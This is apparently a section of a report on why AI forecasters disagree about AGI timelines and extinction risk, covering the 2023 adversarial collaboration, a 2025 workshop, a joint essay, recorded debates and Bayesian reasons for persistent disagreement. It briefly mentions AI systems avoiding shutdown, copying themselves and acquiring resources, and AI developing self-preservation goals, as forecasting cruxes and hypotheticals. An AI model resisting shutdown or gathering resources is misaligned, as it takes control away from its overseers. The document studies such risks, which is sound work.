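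The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the best into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each.

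The sceptics' median forecast of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was due little to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because of how policymakers and the public were reacting to AI after the release of GPT-4.

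This was a hard test of persuasion because the sceptics had already spent four months in the tournament and kept their low forecasts. The researchers had in effect selected people whom the usual arguments hadn't moved.

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed: they didn't understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they differed about matters well beyond AI.

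### Whether they understood each other

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that superforecasters hadn't heard a good case for worrying about AI. So at the end of the 2023 project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side.

The two groups' lists of the best arguments on each side matched closely. Both thought the sceptics' best points included that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for catastrophe is mostly theoretical. Both thought the concerned side's best points included the speed of recent progress and the difficulty of making AI reliably do what people want. The sceptics had also read a set of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind and elsewhere.

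Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap that remained. Participants could state each other's case, yet one side's median estimate was still more than a hundred times the other's. A few participants did complain that the other side misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without having thought hard about it.

### Whether they expected different things by 2030

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happens by 2030 should bring their views closer together. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar organisation will conclude by then that AI outside a laboratory can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

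In the pair of participants that the researchers used as typical, the sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the sceptic hardly would. If METR didn't find them, which both thought more likely, the gap would shrink to about 19 points. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap by a little over one point, or about 5%. The best question in the study would therefore reduce disagreement mostly because the concerned side would worry less if METR didn't find the abilities. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if METR found them, but saw only a 1% chance of that happening.

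The median member of each group would learn nothing about the risk from several popular topics, including whether the US economy grows by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government requires testing of AI systems, and whether apps written entirely by AI reach the top ten in Apple's App Store. Many gains in capability would be only slightly more informative. Seeing an AI reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug would reduce the median concerned participant's uncertainty by about 0.5% and the median sceptic's not at all.

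Another weak crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few other famous mathematics problems. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 20%. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis very probably meets the condition, about three years early. By the participants' own forecasts, this should barely change their estimates of the risk of extinction. The median sceptic would stay at about 0.1%, and the median concerned participant would be at 20%, compared with about 24% if it hadn't happened. AGI forecasters have reacted quite differently. Patel moved his date years earlier, partly because of what AI had done in mathematics, so a question that is worthless for forecasting extinction can still be important for timelines.

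Some of the conditional forecasts were unstable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two disasters, the second larger than the first, their median forecast for the risk of catastrophe after those disasters was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their forecast if the disasters never happened. Participants also predicted their own reactions badly. The concerned group mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, but several of them later lowered their forecasts because governments had started paying attention.

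### Whether they expected different things later

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. That is close to AGI, so the sceptics didn't think AGI was impossible. However, the groups could still disagree about timelines, since a forecaster with a median arrival date of 2035 and one with a median of 2070 could both give 90% by 2100.

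The researchers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people have over other species. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics gave several reasons for expecting AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work this century but not to take over for another three and a half centuries. The last few per cent of tasks might include many of the most important ones, just as unusual cases have been important for self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, and AI might run short of useful data. People might also decide not to deploy powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic considered this 20% likely, compared with 4% for the median concerned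 participant.

Most of the reasons long-timeline forecasters give for expecting AGI late are ones the sceptics applied to what happens after powerful AI arrives. Two people can therefore agree that tacit skills, physical work and slow adoption matter a great deal and still predict AGI arriving decades apart, because one counts these as part of building AGI and the other as part of using it.

The year 2450 shouldn't be taken literally. The question doesn't specify whether AI is in charge if people follow the advice of AI systems they trust, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts four centuries ahead. But the groups also disagreed on a more concrete question, whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant.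 This question is the closest in the study to the disagreement about when AI will transform the economy.

Learning the answer wouldn't have brought the groups together on risk. Ten participants thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI must be under control if it is producing that much wealth, while others thought that AI able to produce it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

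Part of the disagreement about risk was about timing. The researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group's median probability of such an outcome was 40% over the next thousand years, and the sceptics' was 30%. For the period before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%.

### Whether they disagreed about more than AI

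Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than they are.

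One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure" reasoning. Sceptics list what would have to go wrong and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with what would have to go right. As an invented example, suppose catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance given the ones before. The risk is then 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. These results are close to the two groups' starting medians, and no single step in either list looks unreasonable.

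The same choice affects timelines. Forecasters who list everything AI still has to master before it can do every job will get later dates than those who extend the trend and ask what could stop it.

The groups also trusted different people. For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would lower their own estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants mostly treated a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and that they doubted whatever convinced the other side would convince them.

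This is the best supported of the four explanations, but the hardest to test. The researchers don't know why people prefer one style of reasoning to the other. Sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, which made the researchers wonder whether personality plays a part. But 22 people are far too few to tell.

### The 2025 workshop

CSET's July 2025 workshop on automated AI research came closer to addressing timelines. For a day and a half, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society met privately to discuss how AI might speed up its own development and which observable signs would distinguish the possible outcomes.

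Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was there, as were Kapoor and Carlini. In the joint essay that Asterisk published later that year, they recall looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and being surprised to find none.

The failure is less surprising given what each side believed. *AI 2027* predicted that progress would accelerate sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Before that point, it predicted much the same as Kapoor and Narayanan did, that AI would take over some tasks, people would move to others, and the slowest remaining step would limit overall progress. The two views therefore lead to nearly the same predictions until that automation is near. A forecaster whose median is 2033 also has no strong opinion about 2027 to bet on.

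Toner and colleagues report that participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one, though estimates of its likelihood differed widely. Participants also agreed that better data would be valuable, although each camp has ways to explain away results it didn't expect.

They arranged the work of AI research as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. How quickly AI climbs the lower rungs might suggest when it will reach the top. In 2025, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs. The 2026 tests of open-ended research have begun to fill that gap. Forecasters who wait for evidence from the top rung may not get clear data until shortly before full automation.

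### The joint essay

Carlini then brought together three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen) and the two who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and wrote a first draft from his conversations with them. They revised it until they all accepted it. The result, published in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement, several of them relevant to timelines. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

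| What both sides agreed in November 2025 | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| Until strong AGI, automating parts of AI research will speed it up, but not dramatically | In doubt |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | No longer shared |
| In early 2029, AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Overtaken, at least in mathematics |
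| In early 2029, people will still do most jobs | Holding so far |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still fail at errands like booking a flight | Open |
| Strong AGI within a decade would not be a normal technology | Untested |

The agreement about benchmarks explicitly included ARC-AGI-3, which hadn't launched yet and which OpenAI's best model has since solved with an adapted set-up.

Whether AI has sped up research "dramatically" depends on what counts as dramatic. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, a bigger increase than most readers of the essay would have expected within a year. The essay also predicted that AI wouldn't work independently for long periods before strong AGI. That prediction looks weak now that models can complete tasks that take a person a work week.

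The agreement that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 broke down because the short-timeline forecasters changed their forecasts. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the medians of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By the time of the essay, their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, so all three could sign. The two sides sounded closer than they had in April partly because of this shift, which the short-timeline forecasters have since reversed.

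Both sides were wrong about new science. The essay made no exception for mathematics, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that mathematics is unusually easy to check. The *AI 2027* forecasters, who expected faster progress than almost anyone, accepted the same sentence. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters likewise both put the chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 below 10%. When opposing camps agree that AI won't do something for several years, their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both may be making the same mistake.

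The essay also repeats a concession that Narayanan and Kapoor had made elsewhere. They don't expect AI that improves itself to lead to superintelligence, but they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. An adversarial collaboration is supposed to get participants to say in advance what would change their minds, and this does so, though they don't say how much self-improvement would count or how much their views would change.

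### What such work achieves

These exercises have a poor record of changing minds. The 2023 participants spent over a thousand hours in total, and their views barely changed. Forecasters who have changed their views a lot have usually done so in response to events. The concerned group lowered several of its forecasts because of how governments reacted to AI, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because of METR's study of Anthropic.

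The joint exercises have been much better at showing which arguments are a waste of time. At least for extinction risk, it now looks unlikely that the sceptics only need to hear the case for concern, or that a few years of economic data will settle the matter, though both were reasonable beliefs before 2023. The exercises have also found agreement on policy that doesn't show in the forecasts. Six of the joint essay's 11 agreements are about what to do, such as requiring AI companies to be open about their safety measures and not letting AI control critical systems. In the 2023 project, one sceptic thought a 1% chance of AI killing most people called for the same response as a 25% chance.

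The main gap in both projects, for timelines, is that nobody has combined their methods. The 2023 project collected conditional probabilities about extinction, while the joint essay discussed AGI without collecting any. If the essay's five forecasters had each recorded the date they would give if AI solved a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026, or if an AI company's progress doubled, readers could now check whether their forecasts had shifted as much as they said they would. The authors said they were still working together on metrics to distinguish their two futures, and they could add such forecasts in an afternoon.

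## What public debates between forecasters revealed

In November 2023, three forecasters spent an afternoon recording how various events would change their forecasts for AGI. Ajeya Cotra was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI and Ege Erdil at Epoch AI. All three have since revisited their dates in public, so readers can check whose forecasts changed and why.

### The 2023 dialogue

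In *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, including Erdil, debated in writing for three hours. To make sure they were dating the same events, they agreed to estimate when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely, and when humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as it did then. At 2% growth a year, a thousandfold rise would take about 350 years, so a date this century implies a transformed physical economy. Erdil distrusted arguments for such dramatic conclusions, and the group spent most of its time on remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median for those was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, or roughly 2027, 2036 and 2063.

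Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from models that estimate how much compute AGI needs and when companies will have it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the compute needed was a few orders of magnitude lower. Cotra expected AI to need more scale and more tinkering, because models learned poorly from their context and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. A modest difference in compute estimates could change the date a lot, because companies could still enlarge training runs quickly by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years they would have to wait for new factories. Cotra gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to replace remote workers before that slowdown, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

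Erdil thought there was only a 50% chance that such a model captured most of what matters. If it did, he would roughly agree with Cotra, but otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. His median of 40 years combined these two forecasts, and he gave a one-in-five chance that AGI would take more than 175 years.

They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Kokotajlo thought the other two would multiply any estimate by some factor, while he would add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a steady exponential trend to be safe.

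Transfer, the ability to use old skills to learn a very different one quickly, was a crux for Erdil and Cotra. Erdil said he would probably move much closer to Cotra's view if, in 2025, an AI trained on platform and adventure games became decent at its first shooting game after an hour of play. Cotra didn't expect this soon, but thought AI could automate AI research without transfer, by training on exactly that work. Cotra compared such a system to a grizzly bear, which catches salmon by instinct but couldn't learn to code.

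Finally, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario that ended with superintelligence in late 2026, and each forecaster estimated the chance of AGI by 2027 after each stage of the scenario.

| Latest development in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A model clearly better than GPT-4 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| A popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
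| A larger model that plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Millions treat AI as a coworker, and AI researchers are about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| AI does basically all the work of AI research | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Most of these developments would have pushed Kokotajlo and Erdil further apart. The gap between them starts at 44 percentage points, reaches 60 when AI has doubled researchers' productivity, and disappears only when AI does the research itself. That agreement depended on the wording. Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% surprised Cotra, and Erdil explained that he had pictured AI doing basically everything needed to run an AI company. If it could do only the research, he said, his estimate might not change at all.

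Late 2026 looks roughly like the fifth row, about a year behind the scenario's schedule and without the dependable personal assistant it included. Kokotajlo now gives over 50% odds that AI will surpass every expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Both figures are lower than the odds they gave for that row in 2023, as one would expect if the stage arrived late, but they are still far apart.

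### Why Cotra and Erdil moved in early 2025

In 2023, Erdil pictured AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about five years and an AI company earning around $30 billion a year in ten years. The medal took less than two years, and by early 2025 he expected revenue on that scale in 2028 or 2029. He moved his date for AI automating remote jobs earlier, to about 2055. He found revenue the most informative evidence because he had expected its growth to slow by early 2025. He didn't move the date further because AI was getting better at carrying out long plans only about as fast as he had expected.

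Cotra moved further. She had funded tests of tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours, and had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it looked set to do so in half that time. Another forecaster had settled near the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 timelines, and Cotra said hers were now similar. The geometric mean of 4 and 13 years is about seven, which suggests a date in the early 2030s.

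Cotra moved only part of the way to Kokotajlo's date because she had expected to be using an agent that booked flights and restaurants already, and nothing on sale was good enough. Kokotajlo hardly counted this as evidence, since he had expected useful assistants to appear only a year or two before superintelligence.

Arvind Narayanan gives even more weight than Cotra does to AI agents that can reliably run errands. In their 2025 exchange, he treated such an agent as strong evidence against his own view, while she thought very adaptable AI might exist inside a company before the public saw it. The lack of such an agent so far therefore supports Narayanan's late date, moves Cotra's slightly later and has almost no effect on Kokotajlo's.

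### Barnett and Erdil

Matthew Barnett, then Erdil's colleague, had some of the earliest dates at Epoch AI, and Erdil had the latest. In a conversation the organisation recorded in early 2025, they compared when they expected economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in about 35. For growth of 30% a year, Barnett's median was 20 years or slightly more, partly because he was only 70–80% sure that human-level AI would cause it. At 75%, his median date for such growth would be the date by which he thought human-level AI was 67% likely to have arrived.

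Barnett argued that AI had mastered three broad domains in ten years (games, language, then mathematics and reasoning), and that if only three or four remained, AGI might be 10 to 15 years away. Erdil replied that this progress had required increasing compute by about nine orders of magnitude, and that companies couldn't repeat such an increase. Barnett called this a very good point. Erdil also expected new gaps to appear as AI improved, because nobody notices a missing skill while a more basic one is holding AI back.

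To show what was missing, Erdil described a puzzle in which one of ten files contains a password worth $3 and opening each file costs $1. Finding the password costs more than $5 on average, so it is best not to open any files, but models usually started opening them. He thought most jobs need reasoning more like this than like solving a hard mathematics problem. Individual puzzles are poor evidence that AGI is decades away, though, because developers tend to fix the failures they expose. Erdil acknowledged this, but expected that other puzzles, about as difficult for people, would replace them.

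Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way". A forecaster who expects to move their forecast earlier should do so now. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his forecast often enough to show a bias. That was reasonable at the time, but he has since moved his forecast earlier again.

He also said a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency he trusted would shift his view. Models suddenly becoming good at Pokémon games for which they had no walkthrough would impress him more than revenue growth. The rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games is fairly close to the evidence he described.

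### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, they agreed much more than Patel had expected. Both accepted that their probabilities for the next few years did not differ hugely. They agreed that even Erdil's probability is high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the US should stop antagonising China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

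They still disagreed about the odds of a software-only singularity. Another key disagreement was how future AI systems would treat people, and whether it is reassuring that today's systems mostly seem nice. Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause AI development. The last two disputes are not about dates, so the two forecasters could agree on when AGI will arrive and still want different policies.

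Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil made more modest predictions for that year about Steam games and laundry-folding robots. If Erdil's predictions come true, that will do little to settle the argument, because someone who expects superintelligence should expect them too. Their failure would count against both forecasters, but more heavily against Kokotajlo.

The video-game prediction is also odd given Erdil's earlier cruxes. If he expects AI to master unfamiliar games in 2027, his median of 2040 for full automation should already include most of the update from that success. He may expect developers to train AI on many similar games, in which case success would show much less transfer than his original test required.

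### Dates then and now

The table combines these conversations with updates from the AI Futures Project. Dates for different milestones are in separate rows, and Cotra's later date is the estimate worked out above.

| Person | Milestone | Earlier median | Later median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 (2023) | 2027 (early 2025) | Agents improved faster than expected, but large new models came out more slowly |
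| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 (April 2026) | Time horizons doubled faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 was impressive |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up |
| Cotra | 99% of remote jobs | 2036 (2023) | Early 2030s (early 2025) | Agents improved almost twice as fast as expected |
| Erdil | 99% of remote jobs | 2063 (2023) | 2055 (early 2025) | Faster growth in revenue and benchmark scores |
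| Erdil | Full automation | 2055 or later, implied by the row above | 2040 (November 2026) | – |
| Barnett | Growth of 30% a year | Late this century | About 2045 (early 2025) | Updating on AI progress |
| Patel | AI matching the best experts in every field | Most of a decade away (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) | Debates, and AI's progress on checkable work |

Erdil's date for full automation is now 2040. Full automation includes remote jobs, so his date for those can't be later than 2040, which is at least 23 years earlier than his date in 2023. Kokotajlo expected AGI in 2027 when he was asked in 2023. His median later moved to 2030, but he now expects superintelligence in 2027. Nearly all of the convergence therefore came from Erdil, which is some evidence that Kokotajlo had the better forecast in 2023.

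How much they have converged depends on the measure. The gap between their medians has shrunk from 36 years to about 13, but Erdil's median still implies a wait roughly ten times as long as Kokotajlo's, as it did in 2023. Their near-term probabilities show convergence more clearly. In 2023, Kokotajlo's odds of AGI by 2027 were about 16 times Erdil's. His odds of AI surpassing every expert before 2029 are now about five times Erdil's, if his "more than 50%" means 55%.

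Kokotajlo's 2027 date has also caused confusion because it has meant different things. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Readers could also use the scenario to argue that AI was either behind or ahead of schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

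### Proposed bets

Bets would make such claims harder to reinterpret. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposed several with deadlines but no stakes, and a reader turned them into prediction markets on Manifold. The short-timeline side would win one of these bets if each H100, a widely used AI chip, brought in more than $100,000 a year by the end of 2027, up from about $10,000 when the essay appeared. The long-timeline side would win if the figure stayed near $10,000.

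Another bet was that, by mid-2027, the fastest training runs would take a quarter as long as equally large runs 18 months earlier, without much better chips. The essay treats this as a sign of AI improving its own software. A reader pointed out that companies could get the same result by using more chips at once, so the bet wouldn't show whether AI was responsible. A third bet requires three straight years of 6% economic growth per person in a G7 country before capable robots are common. That result would probably come too late to help anyone forecast AGI.

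One reader noted that CoreWeave, which rents out about 250,000 AI chips, would be worth far more than its share price implied if revenue per chip rose tenfold. He first took the price as evidence against short timelines, then bought a few shares in case he was wrong. The price rose by half within two weeks, though another reader attributed the rise to tariffs and other news. Betting money on this dispute is also awkward, since someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 may not care much about a payout in 2028.

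### What live debate does well and badly

Direct questions can reveal the assumptions behind a published date. When Cotra was surprised by Erdil's 95%, Erdil explained what he had imagined. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo immediately corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially.

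Debate can also change a listener's mind. Patel credits his own change of view partly to arguing with people on and off his podcast. Thomas Larsen, a short-timeline forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped him with much of the research and writing for the essay announcing it, so Larsen had far more time to persuade him than a debate allows.

Speakers tend to shift between definitions in conversation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the time until people can no longer change course. In his summary, Patel moves between superintelligence, AI more competent than any expert, and full automation.

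Public debates also need an audience, and audiences reward the most dramatic version of a claim. Patel (2026) gave *Paul Christiano*, his interview with the alignment researcher, a title about being 12 months away from AI that could overthrow the government. Christiano put the chance of that happening within the year at only one in three, assuming no slowdown. His forecast is still striking, because Cotra had guessed in 2023 that his timelines were perhaps a bit longer than her own.

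Preparing for a discussion may be more useful than the discussion itself, even when it is a careful one. Kokotajlo has since run the 2023 exercise several times with other people. Participants told him that having to write out their own median scenario helped them more than discussing it, so later sessions were mostly writing.

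## Why shared evidence has not settled the matter

Kokotajlo and Erdil have argued about AGI since 2023, and each can explain the other's reasons. Both have revised their dates as AI improved, yet Erdil still expects full automation 13 years after Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Aumann's agreement theorem suggests that reasonable people shouldn't be able to keep disagreeing like this.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

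In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved a theorem about two people with the same prior, meaning that they would give every event the same probability if neither had any private information. Each then learns different things and updates correctly. Aumann showed that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

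Aumann's illustration uses a coin that might be biased to any degree. Two people each toss it once in private. One sees heads and gives a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other sees tails and gives 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

This gets harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made. Someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3, so a listener can't tell whether the number is based on one toss or four. The two would have to keep exchanging revised numbers until they agreed.

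AGI forecasters are in this harder situation at best. Some have seen unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an outsider who hears "2027" can't tell how much evidence is behind it. Forecasters also tend to publish a median every few months, often for different milestones, whereas under the theorem they would exchange estimates until nobody changed theirs.

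But imperfect communication can't explain such a large gap. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work showing that similar results hold when people are only fairly sure of each other's opinions. If two people think there is a small chance that one of them is insincere or has misheard, their estimates can differ only slightly.

People who start with different priors can share all their evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree. Nobody can observe a forecaster's prior about AGI directly, but it affects how fast they expect the world to change and which arguments they trust.

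The theory also implies that people shouldn't be able to predict whether the other person's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. If Mary thinks a car is three years old and John has just said six, Mary shouldn't be able to predict that John's next guess will still be above three. But people usually can make such predictions, both in laboratory experiments and in ordinary life. Similarly, anyone who heard Kokotajlo explain why he expects superintelligence in 2027 could have predicted that Erdil's next date would be later than 2027.

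### Weak evidence

Most news about AI is only slightly more likely on one view of timelines than on another. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of beating some benchmark this year on a short-timeline view, and an 85% chance on a long-timeline view. If AI beats the benchmark, a forecaster updates by multiplying their odds in favor of the short-timeline view by the likelihood ratio, 0.90/0.85 ≈ 1.06.

Someone who gave the short-timeline view a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to 10.5%. Ten independent successes of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.06¹⁰ ≈ 1.8, raising the probability from 10% to only about 16%. Reaching even odds would take 39 such successes.

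Ten benchmark results are seldom ten independent events, because one new model may beat several benchmarks at once. A failure would be more informative than a success, with a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67, but it would lower a 10% probability only to about 7%.

Suppose one view gave an event a 60% chance and the other gave it 5%. The event would be 12 times as likely under the first view, so seeing it happen once would raise a person's confidence in that view from 10% to 57%. Some participants at CSET's 2025 workshop looked for near-term questions that divided them this sharply and found none.

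### Assumptions that absorb surprises

A theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. When a prediction fails, either the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they looked for another planet, but it was Newton's theory that was wrong.

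Toner and colleagues describe a similar choice about AI. In 2025, the leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect rapid improvement once developers fixed it.

Both forecasters could be updating correctly. In the made-up example below, a model uses a computer well only if it has the general ability and the tooling is good enough. Both forecasters watch it fail.

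| | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the ability, before the failure | 90% | 30% |
| Model has the ability, after the failure | 84% | 8% |
| Tooling is good enough, before the failure | 40% | 80% |
| Tooling is good enough, after the failure | 6% | 74% |

The short-timeline forecaster had put the chance of a failure at 64%, with 54 of those 64 points coming from cases where the model was able but the tooling was bad, and so mostly blames the tooling. The long-timeline forecaster trusted the tooling and so blames the model. Neither has made a mistake, yet after seeing the same failure, their disagreement about whether the model is able has grown from 60 percentage points to 76.

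In this case, later results favour the fast-progress reading. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Blaming the tooling was legitimate because it led to a prediction that could have failed. A long-timeline forecaster can still reply that developers trained models for such tasks, and that agents remain poor at using professional software such as 3D modelling programs. That reply adds another side assumption, which should also lead to a prediction.

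Long-timeline forecasters can reconcile AI progress with their forecasts in the same way. If AI automates a growing share of research tasks, that looks like the start of an acceleration, unless those tasks are the ones people can most easily specify and check. In that case, faster automation only means AI will reach the difficult tasks sooner and get stuck there.

Alarming evidence can reassure a sceptic who expects people to respond to it with caution. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants in the 2023 collaboration how they would react if researchers showed that several AI models had developed goals such as self-preservation on their own. One sceptic replied that people would then not trust AI to act independently.

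*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the debaters' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Test results mostly bear on factual premises, such as whether AI can use a computer. Whether that ability will help AI take over a whole job is a causal question, and people who agree on the test results can still disagree about it.

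### Reference classes and long arguments

A forecaster without a good model of something can count how often it happened in similar past cases, known as a reference class. The choice of class can change the forecast a lot.

Laplace's rule of succession says that after n trials without a success, the next trial has a 1/(n+2) chance of succeeding. Researchers have been working on AI since 1956. If each year is a trial, they have failed 70 times, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is about 5%. If each tenfold increase in training compute is a trial instead, with 20 so far and three more by 2030, the chance is 12.5%. The history is the same, but the second calculation gives more than twice the probability because compute has been growing so fast.

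The sides in the 2023 collaboration also started from different reference classes. Sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began with what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans appeared. One member of the concerned group lowered their forecast after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened, so arguments about the right base rate can occasionally change someone's mind.

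According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett and Erdil differ in the same way. Barnett relies on AI's recent record, while Erdil relies on evolution, so Barnett gives less weight to the failures of today's agents than Erdil does.

No simple base rate gets near the 60% that forecaster A gave AGI by 2030 in the earlier example. A needs an argument with several steps, perhaps that AI will take over coding, then research, and that research will then accelerate. How much A trusts such arguments matters at least as much as the steps. If the argument, taken at face value, gives 80%, and the forecaster falls back on a base rate of 5% when it fails, then

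forecast = trust × 0.80 + (1 − trust) × 0.05.

Even if two people agree about every step of an argument, one who trusts it 70% ends up at about 58%, and one who trusts it 10% at about 13%. If new evidence raises the argument's estimate to 95%, the first person rises to 68% and the second only to 14%. The gap widens because the evidence changes what the argument implies, but the two disagree about how much to rely on arguments like it.

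Rosenberg and colleagues found a clear example of this difference in trust. They asked concerned and sceptical participants how their estimates of catastrophe would change if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI do what people want. Both groups gave this a 5% chance by 2030. The median concerned participant would have cut their estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic wouldn't have changed theirs. The question let the concerned group choose the experts, which may explain part of the contrast.

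Sceptics have good reason to distrust long arguments, because a mistake at any step can ruin the conclusion. But many predictions of slow progress also depend on several steps. One example is the argument that AI needs data from each workplace, that only wide adoption can supply it, and that adoption takes decades.

### Peers, communities and incentives

Nobody can check all the evidence on AI timelines, so forecasters have to rely on other people, mostly those who already think as they do. In the 2023 collaboration, each group would have learned most from seeing its own peers change their minds.

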